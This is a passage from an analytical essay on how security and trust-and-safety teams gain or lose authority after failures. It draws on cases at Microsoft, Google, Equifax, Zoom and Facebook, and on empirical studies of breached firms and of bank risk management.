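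Security staff lost important arguments in the following years, according to later reporting. In 2016, Microsoft engineer Andrew Harris found a flaw in a widely used Microsoft product while investigating an attack on a large technology company. ProPublica reported in 2024 that he warned Microsoft repeatedly and it rebuffed him every time. Microsoft was then preparing a major bid for the US government's cloud computing business. According to CPO Magazine's summary of Harris's account, a product leader told him that acknowledging the flaw would shake customers' confidence.

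Harris left in August 2020. The SolarWinds attack, one of the largest cyberattacks in US history, became public within months. Russian hackers had used the same flaw to take data from federal agencies, including, according to ProPublica, the one that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. A fix could have limited what they took, but it would not have kept them out altogether, because they got into many networks through an update to another company's software.

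Microsoft responded to SolarWinds, a very visible failure, by hiring Charlie Bell from Amazon's cloud business in 2021 to run a new security organisation. Uren (2026), in *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*, recalls a 2022 profile of Bell in the technology news site The Information. It described long-serving managers resisting his proposals for dealing with flaws faster because they thought he was setting too high a standard. The failure had given the safety function a senior executive, but he could not make the product groups follow him, so it had much less power than his appointment suggested.

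A former Microsoft security engineer gives a broader explanation in Unmitigated Risk's *Navigating Security and Innovation*. He thinks the company lost its commitment to security around the time it began to see security as something to sell rather than a way to keep its promises to customers, though he thinks the Windows team kept more of that commitment than the cloud teams did. If he is right, the 2014 reorganisation can't be the whole cause, and the habits formed after 2002 lasted longest where people learned them first.

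### Storm-0558 and the review board

In May and June 2023 a hacking group read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The US government had set up the board, a group of officials and industry experts, to investigate major cyberattacks.

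The attack used forged login tokens. When someone signs in to a Microsoft email account, an identity system issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The mail server lets in anyone whose token has a valid signature. Storm-0558 had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and could make its own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw made the business email system accept it too. The group could therefore open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

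Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed this after running into trouble while strengthening its consumer key systems. This is the kind of postponed maintenance that produces the capability trap, because the delay appeared harmless for two years.

The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its security staff had written, called Big Yellow Taxi. The alert used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. The staff called Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft assigned teams to test 46 hypotheses about how the group might have obtained the key, but nine months later it still didn't know.

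In April 2024 the board reported that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate", and that the company had given too low a priority to security investment and risk management. The board had also questioned other large cloud providers and found that they used protections that Microsoft lacked. This makes it harder to blame the breach on bad luck or the attackers' skill.

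The board also criticised Microsoft's honesty about the breach. In September 2023 the company published a post giving a probable explanation of how it lost the key. By November it had admitted to the board that the post was inaccurate, but it did not correct it until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

In a passage quoted by GeekWire, the board wrote that Microsoft had "drifted away" from the attitude behind Gates's memo. It wanted the chief executive and directors to oversee security themselves and to hold senior managers responsible for it. It also suggested that Microsoft consider delaying new features until it had made substantial security improvements.

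Microsoft replied that no organisation is immune to attackers with such resources. It accepted that recent events had shown that it needed a new culture of engineering security in its own networks, and said it had already assigned engineers to work on older systems and enforce security standards.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft had started its response, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, about four months after the breach became public and five months before the board's report. The report can't have caused the launch, but the government had already announced the inquiry in August. In TechTarget's *Infosec professionals praise CSRB report on Microsoft breach*, security consultant John Bambenek said he suspected Microsoft had launched the initiative partly because it guessed what the board would say. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro had seen no real improvement from it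 by April 2024. He doubted that the board would have called for the chief executive's direct attention if the initiative had any real power.

The larger changes came in May 2024, a month after the report. By then Microsoft had also disclosed that a Russian group, Midnight Blizzard, had got into its corporate email. Microsoft said in *Security above all else* (2024) that it was adding the board's recommendations and lessons from the Russian breach to the initiative. In *Prioritizing security above all else*, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told employees to "do security" if it conflicted with another priority. This repeated Gates's instruction of 22 years earlier almost exactly.

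This time, part of the senior leadership team's pay would depend on progress towards the company's security plans. The former engineer at Unmitigated Risk objected that executives would earn the money by meeting milestones the company had set, whether or not those milestones made its products safer.

He thought putting deputy CISOs in the product groups was probably the most important organisational change. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by September 2024 Microsoft had named 13 of them, each covering an area such as its Azure cloud business, AI or gaming, and had set up a council to oversee security across the company. The arrangement is meant to keep security people close to the design work, which Budd saw as an advantage in 2014, while giving them the rank and central organisation that the 2014 arrangement had weakened.

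By April 2025 Microsoft had also put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months into the initiative, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). That is about 31,000 years of work, more than fifty times the highest estimate for the 2002 halt. But the company was much larger by then, and the new figure covers well over a year. It also measures work done, not staff. Most of those engineers probably still answered to product managers, who could later move them to other work.

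Unlike in 2002, Microsoft did not stop product development for its Secure Future Initiative (SFI). Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* uses this to dismiss the company's claim that the initiative was the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history. The claim may well be true if measured by hours of work. But a halt is a better sign of authority, because it shows that security can take priority over a release date even when the company is in a hurry, as Microsoft was with AI in 2024. Nadella wrote only that security would "in some cases" come before new features.

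Bell's tenure gives the clearest before-and-after comparison. He ran security under the same chief executive from 2021 until early 2026. In 2022 managers could resist his standards. From May 2024 he had the chief executive's public order behind him, and senior executives had pay at stake. Uren, who had predicted in 2021 that Bell would struggle, thinks Microsoft took security seriously only after the board's report, and describes a short period when Bell could get things done.

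The comparison can't separate the effect of the report from the effects of the breach and the Russian intrusion disclosed in January. But it suggests that a breach may add less to a security team's authority than an official inquiry that blames the company's management. Storm-0558 alone led to an initiative that outsiders found weak. SolarWinds also became a scandal, but no comparable report on Microsoft's culture followed.

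### Whether it has lasted

In April 2024, Bambenek said that complacency tends to return about two years after a major breach, so the test of Microsoft's commitment would be whether it lasted until 2026.

Much of the structure is still there. Microsoft's July progress report, *Securing our future* (2026), says that the deputy CISOs and a central register of security risks remain in place. Logins that resist phishing, where attackers trick people into giving up their passwords, now cover 99.97% of combinations of user and device. The company has removed public access from more than 732,000 resources on its network. Three of the initiative's objectives have reached their target, three are close and twelve have made significant progress, according to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026).

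These figures come from Microsoft, and they measure the protections installed, not the security team's authority. A company can give nearly everyone a safer login even if no security officer has ever delayed a product. Geller (2026), in *Accountability, oversight and AI*, also reported in September that company leaders were seeing results from the overhaul. The Trump administration has disbanded the Cyber Safety Review Board, the organisation best placed to check these claims.

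Bell's departure from the job is the first evidence that the commitment is weakening. In February 2026 Nadella announced in *Updates in two of our core priorities* (Nadella, 2026) that Hayete Gallot, previously at Google's cloud business, would take over security and report to Nadella. Bell moved to a role in engineering quality. Uren noted that Nadella praised Gallot's work on sales and on products such as Windows and Office, and wrote at length about growth in security products. Uren concluded that Microsoft now cared more about selling security products than about making its products secure, and that it had relaxed because government pressure had gone.

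Uren reads a lot into one announcement. Nadella called security a core priority, and said that he and Bell had planned the change for some time because Bell wanted to go back to working as an engineer. But later events fit Uren's view fairly well. In July The Information reported that Gallot had replaced several senior executives and was moving teams towards AI security products. *Microsoft's New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul* (PYMNTS, 2026), which relayed the report, said the changes led to several hundred layoffs. Microsoft declined to comment. The cuts were in the business that sells security products, so they may not have reduced the number of people protecting Microsoft's own systems.

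Here is how each period scores on the five markers. The scores are judgements, and the ones for dissent rest on the thinnest evidence.

| Period | Reporting line | Resources | Right to stop a product | Information and dissent | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, before the memo | Low: response team sat in server marketing | Low | Low, apart from the .NET pause | Medium: staff knew of flaws but met resistance | Low: two initiatives in a year, neither company-wide |
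| 2002–2014 | High: new executives, with Gates's backing | High | High: development halt, then final review | High: staff could cite the memo | High: about 12 years |
| 2014–2023 | Medium: inside the cloud division, then a new organisation under Bell | Medium | Low: managers resisted fixes | Low: Harris's warnings failed | Low: Bell met resistance within about a year |
| Nov 2023–2025 | High: chief executive's direct attention | High | Medium: "Do security", but no halt | Medium: a deputy CISO for each product area | Medium: the May 2024 changes outlasted the first scandal |
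| 2026 | High: Gallot reports to Nadella | Medium: layoffs on the product side | Medium: no known use of a veto | Medium: deputies and risk register remain | Too early to score |

Microsoft's two recoveries differed most in the authority to stop a product. After 2002, the company turned a temporary halt in development into a permanent review that could block a release. After 2024, it relied more on linking executives' pay to security and on placing security officers close to the engineers. The later approach may suit cloud services better, but it leaves outsiders with less to check.

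The second recovery is also recent. In July 2026 the Secure Future Initiative was two years and eight months old. When the Trustworthy Computing programme was that old, in 2004, Microsoft had only just made the programme's security requirements compulsory, and it did not break up the group behind them for another ten years.

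## Other companies after data breaches, and studies across many firms

Google, Equifax and Zoom also changed how they handled security after public failures. Like Microsoft, they are famous cases, so they can show how a failure leads to change but not how often it does. Studies of hundreds of firms are better evidence of how often this happens, although most measure spending or board committees, not what a security chief can stop.

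### Google after the 2010 intrusion

In mid-December 2009 Google found that attackers from China had broken into its corporate network and stolen intellectual property. Google disclosed this on 12 January 2010 in *A new approach to China* and reported that the attack had also hit at least twenty other large companies.

A few hours later, Google began encrypting all traffic between Gmail and its users by default. According to Associated Press' *Google's Gmail adds security after China hacking* (2010), it had not done so before because encryption can slow the service down. Most of the work on this change came before the attack. Users could switch the encryption on from 2008, and security researchers signed a letter in 2009 asking Google to make it the default. Sam Schillace, an engineering director at Google, said the company had been preparing the change for about six months. When news of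 the attack broke, the Gmail team decided not to wait any longer.

The encryption wouldn't have stopped the attack either, as the campaign group Consumer Watchdog pointed out while praising the change. The encryption protects a message on its way from a user's computer to Google, for example over a café's wireless network, but these attackers were already inside Google.

BeyondCorp, a project in which Google rebuilt its corporate network over the following years, fits the attack much better than the change to Gmail's default settings. Most companies then trusted any computer inside the office network, so an intruder who took over one employee's machine could use it to reach many others. Under BeyondCorp, Google checks the user and the device at every request, wherever it comes from. The project cost far more than the Gmail change and affected every employee, so the security staff behind it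 probably had strong support from senior executives.

Most of the other companies that the attackers targeted never confirmed it publicly, so they would make a good comparison group. If they rebuilt their networks as often as the companies that did confirm it, then publicity made little difference and the intrusion itself was enough to prompt the rebuilding.

### Equifax after 2017

On 7 September 2017 Equifax, which keeps credit records on most American adults, announced a breach affecting 143 million people. The number later rose to 148 million. Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee investigated for 14 months, and the committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) calls the breach "entirely preventable".

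Equifax had taken security seriously before. Harvard Business School's *Data Breach at Equifax* (2022) reports that chief executive Richard Smith had brought in Tony Spinelli, a security expert who modernised the company's defences, rehearsed possible breaches and set up crisis teams that could work around the clock. By 2017 Spinelli had left. His successor reported to the chief legal officer, while the chief information officer ran the computers the security staff were supposed to protect.

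Many security experts recommend taking security out of the IT department, because an IT boss may put deadlines ahead of security. At Equifax this separation left the security staff without control over repairs. In March 2017 they told colleagues to fix a flaw in Apache Struts, common web software, within 48 hours. Nobody fixed it on the system that handled consumers' disputes, and attackers got in through that system. The House Oversight Committee said unclear lines of authority had led to a gap between making IT policy and carrying it out.

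Equifax had also let more than 300 security certificates expire. These are digital credentials, and some monitoring tools can't inspect encrypted traffic without a valid one. One of Equifax's had been out of date for 19 months, so the company couldn't see the stolen data leaving.

Smith, the chief information officer and the security chief all left within three weeks of the announcement. In February 2018 Equifax hired a new chief information security officer, Jamil Farshchi, who had helped the retailer Home Depot respond to its own breach. That July he told CyberScoop about his three-part plan to change the company's security culture. He reported to the chief executive, so the top security job had gained rank.

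Legal orders then made some of the changes hard to reverse. In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million in a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and other federal and state authorities. The settlement required the board to certify compliance each year and an outside assessor to examine the company's security every two years. In a related settlement with consumers, Equifax promised to spend at least $1 billion on security over five years.

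Equifax is good evidence that a failure can give a security team authority it would not otherwise have had, because the gap between security and IT had existed for years. It is weaker evidence that a failure makes that authority last, because after 2019 an Equifax executive who wanted to cut the security budget had to consider the settlements as well as the memory of the breach, while Spinelli's programme had no settlements to protect it.

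### Zoom's 90-day freeze

Zoom's daily meeting participants rose from about 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020, as the pandemic closed offices and schools. Journalists and researchers soon found a series of privacy problems. Eric Yuan, the chief executive, wrote on 1 April that he was "deeply sorry", according to SiliconANGLE's *Zoom CEO ‘deeply sorry’ after privacy issues, promises improvements* (2020). He promised outside tests of Zoom's defences and stopped work on new features for 90 days.

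During the freeze, engineers were to work on security and privacy instead. A week later Zoom (2020) announced a council of CISOs from other companies and hired Alex Stamos as an outside adviser. The council included the security chiefs of Netflix, VMware and Uber, according to the University of Alberta's *Statement on Zoom's Privacy and Security Issues*.

Stopping feature work while demand was growing rapidly was an expensive decision, comparable to Microsoft's halt in 2002. Yuan made it himself, which showed that the chief executive could put security first for three months but didn't give Zoom's security staff the power to do so afterward. The outside CISOs could give advice, but they had full-time jobs elsewhere and no veto.

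Zoom (2020) reported at the end of the 90 days that the programme had embedded security and privacy permanently in the company. The clearest lasting requirement came from its November 2020 settlement with the FTC, which had alleged that Zoom had misled users about its encryption since at least 2016. The settlement required Zoom's staff to review software updates for security flaws, so security remained part of every release after the freeze ended. Even without a scandal, Zoom would have needed a larger security team in 2020 because it had twenty times as many participants.

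The table compares the three companies on the five markers of authority.

| Company | Reporting line | Resources | Right to stop a product | Information and dissent | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No known change | Higher: rebuilt its network | No known change | Unclear | High: kept the new network design |
| Equifax | Higher: from chief legal officer to chief executive | Higher: at least $1 billion over five years | Unclear | Higher: board must certify compliance | High, with legal backing |
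| Zoom | Unclear | Much higher for 90 days | Higher: freeze, then required reviews of updates | Higher: outside council | Medium: freeze ended, legal duties remained |

### Comparing attacked firms with similar firms

A link between strong safety teams and failures could arise because failures lead companies to strengthen their teams, because strong teams prevent failures, or because well-run companies have both stronger teams and fewer failures.

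Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, tested whether an attack leads American public companies to strengthen their oversight of risk. Their sample covers 307 successful attacks on 224 firms between 2005 and 2017. It includes many breaches that never became famous, because state laws require companies to notify people whose personal data they have lost.

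Kamiya and colleagues studied how firms responded to attacks in which thieves got financial information, such as card numbers. They used a method called difference-in-differences, matching each attacked firm with firms of similar size, debt and share performance in the same industry, then comparing how the two groups changed between the three years before the attack and the three years after. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of firms whose boards explicitly monitor risk rises from 40% to 70% among attacked firms and from 40% to 51% among matched firms. The estimated effect of the attack is 30 minus 11, or 19 percentage points, whereas someone studying only the attacked firms would attribute all 30 points to the attack.

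The actual estimate was also 19 percentage points. Nearly all of it came from boards giving the job to a particular committee. Attacked firms also became 13.6 points more likely to have a board committee with "risk" in its name. The effect on monitoring was about 16 points in the year of the attack, 17 in the next year and 29 in the year after that. Board interest didn't fade over these three years, but that is too short a period to rule out a much later decline like the one at Microsoft.

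Boards also changed how they paid chief executives. Total pay didn't change significantly, but the share paid in bonuses fell by 5 percentage points and the share in stock options fell by 6.6, while the share in restricted stock rose by 10.4. Options pay out if the share price rises, and their value can't drop below zero if it falls, so they reward taking risks more than stock does. Boards seem to have wanted more caution from their chief executives as well as more oversight.

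None of this shows what happened to the security teams. A CISO can take a warning to a risk committee, but Facebook's board had an audit committee in 2017, and Stamos still got into trouble for what he told it.

The estimate could also be too high, because firms without a risk committee were more likely to suffer an attack, and some victims may have set one up anyway to catch up with other firms. On the other hand, an attack probably frightened similar firms too, as their share prices fell by an average of 0.37% in the three days around the announcement. If their boards then paid more attention to risk, comparing the victims with them makes the estimate too low.

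In the earlier version, *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?* (2018), Kamiya and colleagues used a simple model to examine why firms respond to attacks. In this model, a firm that already knew its risks and had enough money would repair the damage and carry on as before. A change of policy means that the firm learned something from the attack or that its managers overreacted, but it isn't possible to tell which from the study.

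The same data can be used to test the claim that most empowerments follow a failure. Kamiya and colleagues studied which firms attackers hit, using roughly 50,000 firm-years of data, or about 17,000 three-year periods. The data included 307 attacks, so fewer than 2% of those periods contained one. Under the formula for the two readings of "mainly", attacked firms would need to strengthen their oversight about 50 times as often as other firms to account for most of the cases. Even if every attacked firm did so, they would account for most of the cases only if fewer than about 2% of other firms strengthened their oversight in a three-year period.

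That is very unlikely, given how many large enterprises in the IANS survey had raised security to executive rank over a similar period. So an attack probably does make a firm more likely to act, as claimed, but most firms that act are probably not responding to an attack of their own. The calculation leaves out breaches that involved no personal data, and it counts firms that reacted to a competitor's breach as having acted without a failure.

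### What breached firms spend money on

Some of the money companies spend after a breach goes to protecting their image. Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022), in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, combined records of breaches with firms' job advertisements and found that breached firms sought more cybersecurity, public relations and legal staff. They often recruited for public relations first. This isn't necessarily cynical, since companies need lawyers after a breach. But counting all the new jobs would overstate how much the security team gained, and some of the security vacancies may have been to replace people who had left.

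It is hard to find a reliable baseline for judging whether breached firms move their CISOs closer to the chief executive faster than other firms do. The consultancy EMA (2026) reports that the share of CISOs under a chief information or technology officer fell from 54% in 2023 to 30% in 2025, while the share reporting to the chief executive tripled to 42%. In the IANS survey, however, 64% of CISOs had an IT boss. The two firms surveyed different groups of people, and the 34-point gap between their results is larger than the 24-point fall that EMA found.

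### Whether early spending prevents breaches

In *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector* (2014), Kwon and Johnson asked whether security investments work better when made before a breach (proactive) or in response to one (reactive). They studied 2,386 American healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*.

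Kwon and Johnson used a Cox model, which estimates how quickly failures occur among organisations that haven't yet had one. In simplified form, it is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁ × proactive + *β*₂ × reactive + other factors)

Here *h*(*t*) is the failure rate at time *t*, and *h*₀(*t*) is the rate when every term in the brackets is zero. If exp(*β*₁) were 0.8, each extra proactive investment would be associated with a 20% lower failure rate at any given time. In the actual results, failure rates were lower with proactive investments than with reactive ones. Johnson (2013) adds in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* that proactive spending was also more cost-effective, and urges hospitals to "stop chasing the past".

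This could be true, but the comparison is skewed because only a hospital that has already had a breach can invest reactively. For example, if 1,000 well-run hospitals each have a 2% yearly chance of a breach and 1,000 badly run ones each have a 10% chance, about 20 well-run and 100 badly run hospitals will suffer a breach in the first year. If those hospitals then buy a useless security product, their average chance of another breach the next year will be about 8.7%. If an even mix of the two kinds had bought it in advance, their average chance would be 6%. Early buyers would look safer even though the product did nothing. Researchers can adjust for a hospital's size and type, but the quality of its management is much harder to measure.

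Kwon and Johnson also found that proactive investments helped less when organisations made them under external pressure than when they made them voluntarily. This may be because people use a security system better when they wanted it, or because the hospitals that volunteer are the well-run ones. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), who also studied hospitals, offer some support for the first explanation. They argue that some organisations adopt security measures mostly for show, which affects how much they benefit. If so, the legal orders at Equifax and Zoom may have done more to preserve security programmes than to make them effective.

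### Banks before and after two crises

Banks are a useful comparison because they have had risk managers for decades and must publish a good deal about them. These managers are supposed to stop traders and executives from taking bets that usually pay off but occasionally lose a fortune. A safety team that has to object to a profitable product is in a similar position.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) scores 72 large American banking groups on how strong their risk management was from 1994 to 2009. Four of the six parts of the score concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two cover the financial experience of the board's risk committee and how often it meets. The score measures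 rank and access to the board fairly well, but it doesn't show whether a risk officer ever stopped a trade.

Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and higher profits during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli measured extreme losses by the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, about 12 a year. A score one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an average bank and one in the top sixth, was associated with losses about 11% smaller on those days.

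Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years between 1995 and 2010, because cautious banks may both appoint strong risk officers and avoid dangerous loans. This comparison removes any permanent difference in culture between banks. A higher score in one year was still followed by extreme losses about 13% smaller in the next. In an average year, that would reduce the typical fall on the worst days from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

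A bank's attitude to risk can change, though. A new chief executive might promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest assets in the same year, and the promotion would then appear to have caused the sale. Ellul and Yerramilli think that the risk officer's authority and the bank's changing attitude both affect risk. Their further tests suggest that changing attitudes can't explain the whole result, but they describe the two explanations as very hard to separate. Their study is still the best evidence here that giving a team authority early reduces failures, because it measures authority directly and before the losses.

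They also looked at what banks did after Russia defaulted on its debts in 1998, when many banks lost heavily. The risk management scores of the banks that suffered most rose no faster than other banks' scores between 1998 and 2000, between 2000 and 2003, or between 2003 and 2006, and on average they stayed lower through 2009. If failure brings authority, these banks should have strengthened their risk management more than the others.

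The two studies define failure differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding on cyberattacks. Ellul and Yerramilli counted a bank as badly hit if its worst days in 1998 were worse than the median, so half the banks counted as failures. Many of them had nothing to explain to the public beyond a bad year that everyone else was having too, whereas a company that loses its customers' card numbers has to write to each customer. The study also covered only 72 banks, so it could have missed a modest effect.

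Scores across the industry did jump in 2000, possibly in response to the Russian crisis, a 1999 law that let banks expand into new businesses, or both. The share of banks with a chief risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% in 2008, with no sign that the worst-hit banks appointed one earlier than others. So a crisis may lead an industry to give its risk managers more authority, with little extra effect at the firms that did worst.

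Every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, so having one clearly wasn't enough. Ellul and Yerramilli considered whether banks appoint risk managers to satisfy regulators while leaving the real power with traders. The job was among the five best paid at the bank in only about a fifth of their observations. Banks with stronger risk management had higher share returns during the crisis, but not in other years. Investors therefore gave banks little reason to strengthen risk management in good times, and rewarded it mainly when it was too late to start.

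### Executives who lose their jobs

The person in charge of security or technology can lose their job after a breach, even if the security team gets more money. The chief information officers of Equifax and Target left after large breaches, and researchers writing for LSE cite both cases to explain why they looked for systematic evidence.

*The impact of information security breach incidents on CIO turnover* found that breaches caused by weaknesses in a company's systems made the chief information officer 72% more likely to leave. If 10% would leave in an ordinary year, about 17% would leave after such a breach, so most would still keep their jobs. Breaches caused by fraud or human error had no such effect. This suggests that boards try to distinguish what an executive could have prevented from bad luck. But the categories can be hard to apply. Equifax's unpatched server was a weakness in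 its systems, but it was unpatched because people didn't follow an instruction.

Other evidence on dismissals is mixed. Kamiya and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hilary, Segal and Zhang that found no significant change in executive departures after breaches. The study covered all kinds of breach, including staff mishandling data, which may have hidden an effect limited to serious technical failures. Security Magazine's *One third of organizations changed leadership after a cyberattack* reports a survey of more than 1,600 security and IT leaders for the security company Rubrik. Nearly all of them had experienced an attack in the past year, so the survey had almost no comparison group, and some of the leadership changes might have happened anyway.

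A dismissal can help a security team if the company then makes the job more powerful, as Equifax did. It can also be a substitute for reform, because replacing one person costs much less than replacing old computers. The new CISO may then have the same budget and boss as the old one.

The threat of dismissal also affects what executives are willing to disclose. Uber fired its security chief, Joe Sullivan, in 2017 over his handling of a 2016 breach, and a jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing a federal investigation into the company's security. Sullivan disputes the popular account that he paid people to delete stolen data and covered it up. According to SecurityWeek, he told a conference in 2023 that he was on holiday when Uber fired him and heard the news from other people. A security chief could conclude from his case that hiding a breach is dangerous, but one who has seen peers at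 other companies lose their jobs after honest disclosures might also hesitate to look too hard for the next breach.

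## Trust and safety teams at social media companies, 2016 to 2026

Facebook told Congress in 2017 that it had about 10,000 people working on safety and security, and by 2021 it said it had 40,000. Between those years, it broke up two teams that had given it unwelcome warnings. So a company can hire many safety staff without giving them much more authority. It can also cut them later, as much of the industry did from late 2022.

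### Teams that began with everyday abuse

eBay was using the phrase "trust and safety" by 1999, according to *Content Moderation Futures*. Its founder, Pierre Omidyar, wanted buyers and sellers to police one another, while Meg Whitman, who became chief executive in 1998, wanted a "well-lit marketplace" that the company regulated. Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, traces the department through company documents and attributes its rise to the corporate pressures on a start-up that was becoming a public multinational. The explanation doesn't depend on any one scandal.

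PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel wrote in *Zero to One* that the payments company was losing more than $10 million a month to credit card fraud in 2000. To reduce these losses, its engineers built software that flagged suspicious payments for people to check.

According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, early efforts elsewhere dealt mostly with spam and much less with harassment or extremism. Companies also set up many teams partly to comply with laws, such as the American copyright law of 1998. This is one reason some of these teams still work closely with the legal department.

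Maxim, Parecki and Cornett, who worked at Zoom, write in *How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year* that such teams are "most often born in a crisis". Zoom gave trust and safety its own team in May 2020, after intruders had begun disrupting online lessons and church services. But their other examples of a crisis include cryptocurrency scammers contacting an app's users and fake reviews that steal people's passwords, which a company can notice before any journalist does. Eric Gilbert, a professor at the University of Michigan, said in a workshop for *Content Moderation Futures* that at least two start-ups he knew of had moderated almost nothing until somebody with a friend at the company complained.

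The early teams therefore count against the claim that companies wait for a visible failure, but much less against the weaker claim that companies wait until a harm causes losses they can measure. PayPal could see its fraud losses every month, just as Du Pont could see its bills for broken pumps. In 2015 Facebook had no comparable monthly figure for foreign propaganda.

### Facebook's hiring after the 2016 election

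Facebook first promised many more content reviewers in May 2017, after people had broadcast killings and suicides on its live video service. Mark Zuckerberg said the company would add 3,000 to the 4,500 it already had.

Facebook made its second promise after the discovery of Russian propaganda on the site. In September 2017 it disclosed that a Russian organisation had run hundreds of fake accounts and spent about $100,000 on advertising. By the end of October it had told Congress that as many as 126 million people might have seen the organisation's posts. At the hearings that autumn, the company promised to double its safety and security staff to 20,000 by the end of 2018. Zuckerberg warned investors that the spending would significantly reduce profits.

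| Date | Group counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Content reviewers | 4,500, with 3,000 more promised |
| Autumn 2017 | All safety and security workers | About 10,000, with 20,000 promised by the end of 2018 |
| End of 2018 | All safety and security workers | More than 30,000 |
| 2021 | All safety and security workers | 40,000 |
| 2025 | All safety and security workers | 40,000 |

Facebook's safety workforce roughly tripled, growing 50% larger than the company had promised. Monthly users grew by only about 9% during 2018, so ordinary growth can't explain the increase. This is some of the best evidence that a visible failure can bring a safety team resources it would not otherwise have had.

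About half of the 30,000 were content reviewers, and outside contractors employed many of them. A reviewer decides in seconds whether a post breaks a rule and has no say over what Facebook builds. The company said in 2021 that it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016. That was only about 4% of its revenue over the period. Matthew Katsaros, a former researcher at Facebook and Twitter, told a *Content Moderation Futures* workshop that he didn't know whether the spending had made the problem any better.

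In March 2018, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. The company had known about the transfer since December 2015, when *The Guardian* first reported it. Sandy Parakilas, who worked on privacy at Facebook in 2011 and 2012, said he had warned senior executives that outside developers could misuse the data they collected.

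The lasting change came from the Federal Trade Commission. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a 20-year order. The order required it to assess the privacy risks of every new or altered product before launch, set up an independent privacy committee on its board, and appoint compliance officers whom Zuckerberg could not remove on his own. This made review by Facebook's privacy staff a legal condition of release, but the staff who dealt with propaganda, harassment and violence got no comparable authority.

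### What happened to the people who warned

In *Introduction to Trust and Safety*, the opening of his textbook, Alex Stamos partly excuses Sheryl Sandberg for rebuking him after he briefed the board's audit committee in September 2017. Zuckerberg had given her the parts of the company he didn't consider critical, including information security and most of the safety teams. The executives who ran product and engineering had the real influence. They decided which features Facebook would ship and how to measure success, and Sandberg had to deal with the consequences.

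In December 2017, weeks after promising to double its safety staff, Facebook gave the daily duties of its security chief, Stamos, to other managers. By March 2018 his security team had shrunk from 120 people to three because the company had moved staff into the product and infrastructure divisions, according to Dark Reading's *Facebook CISO Stamos to Depart from the Social Media Firm* (2018). In a *New York Times* passage quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Security Chief Said To Leave After Clashes Over Disinformation*, current and former employees said that Stamos had pushed to investigate and disclose the Russian activity, and that executives had persuaded him to stay until August because his departure would look bad.

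Stamos disputed some of this. He wrote on Twitter that his role had changed but he was still "fully engaged" with his work, as SiliconANGLE's *Facebook security chief will leave the company amid Russian disinformation scandal* (2018) reported, and he also disputed the newspaper's account in an internal memo. In the same memo, he told colleagues that Facebook had to pick sides on clear moral or humanitarian issues, according to Fleishman's *Facebook Must 'Pick Sides' When Confronting Moral Issues, Departing Security Chief Says* (2018).

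The other 117 people had mostly changed managers, not lost their jobs. If product executives held the power, moving security staff into their divisions could even have given the staff more influence over designs. Microsoft made roughly this argument to defend breaking up its own group in 2014. But Facebook didn't appoint a new chief security officer when Stamos left, so nobody with that title could go to the audit committee as he had.

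Facebook's civic integrity team had about 200 people and worked on elections and political violence. The company dissolved it in early December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, and spread its members across other teams. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team, later told *60 Minutes* that the company had relaxed because the election had passed without riots. On 6 January 2021 a crowd stormed the US Capitol, and some of those involved had used Facebook to organise. Facebook said it had merged the team into a larger integrity group so that its methods could reach more parts of the company.

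The timing fits Haugen's account well, though it doesn't rule out Facebook's, since companies do reorganise after a big project. But this team worked on political violence, and the weeks between an American election and the handover of power were an odd time to break it up.

Haugen copied thousands of internal documents, gave them to journalists and regulators, and testified to the Senate in October 2021. The disclosures led Facebook to pause its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13, as critics had wanted for months, but also to restrict which employees could read internal discussions about safety and elections. Haugen had been able to collect the documents because so many staff could read them, so the next employee with concerns would have less evidence to draw on.

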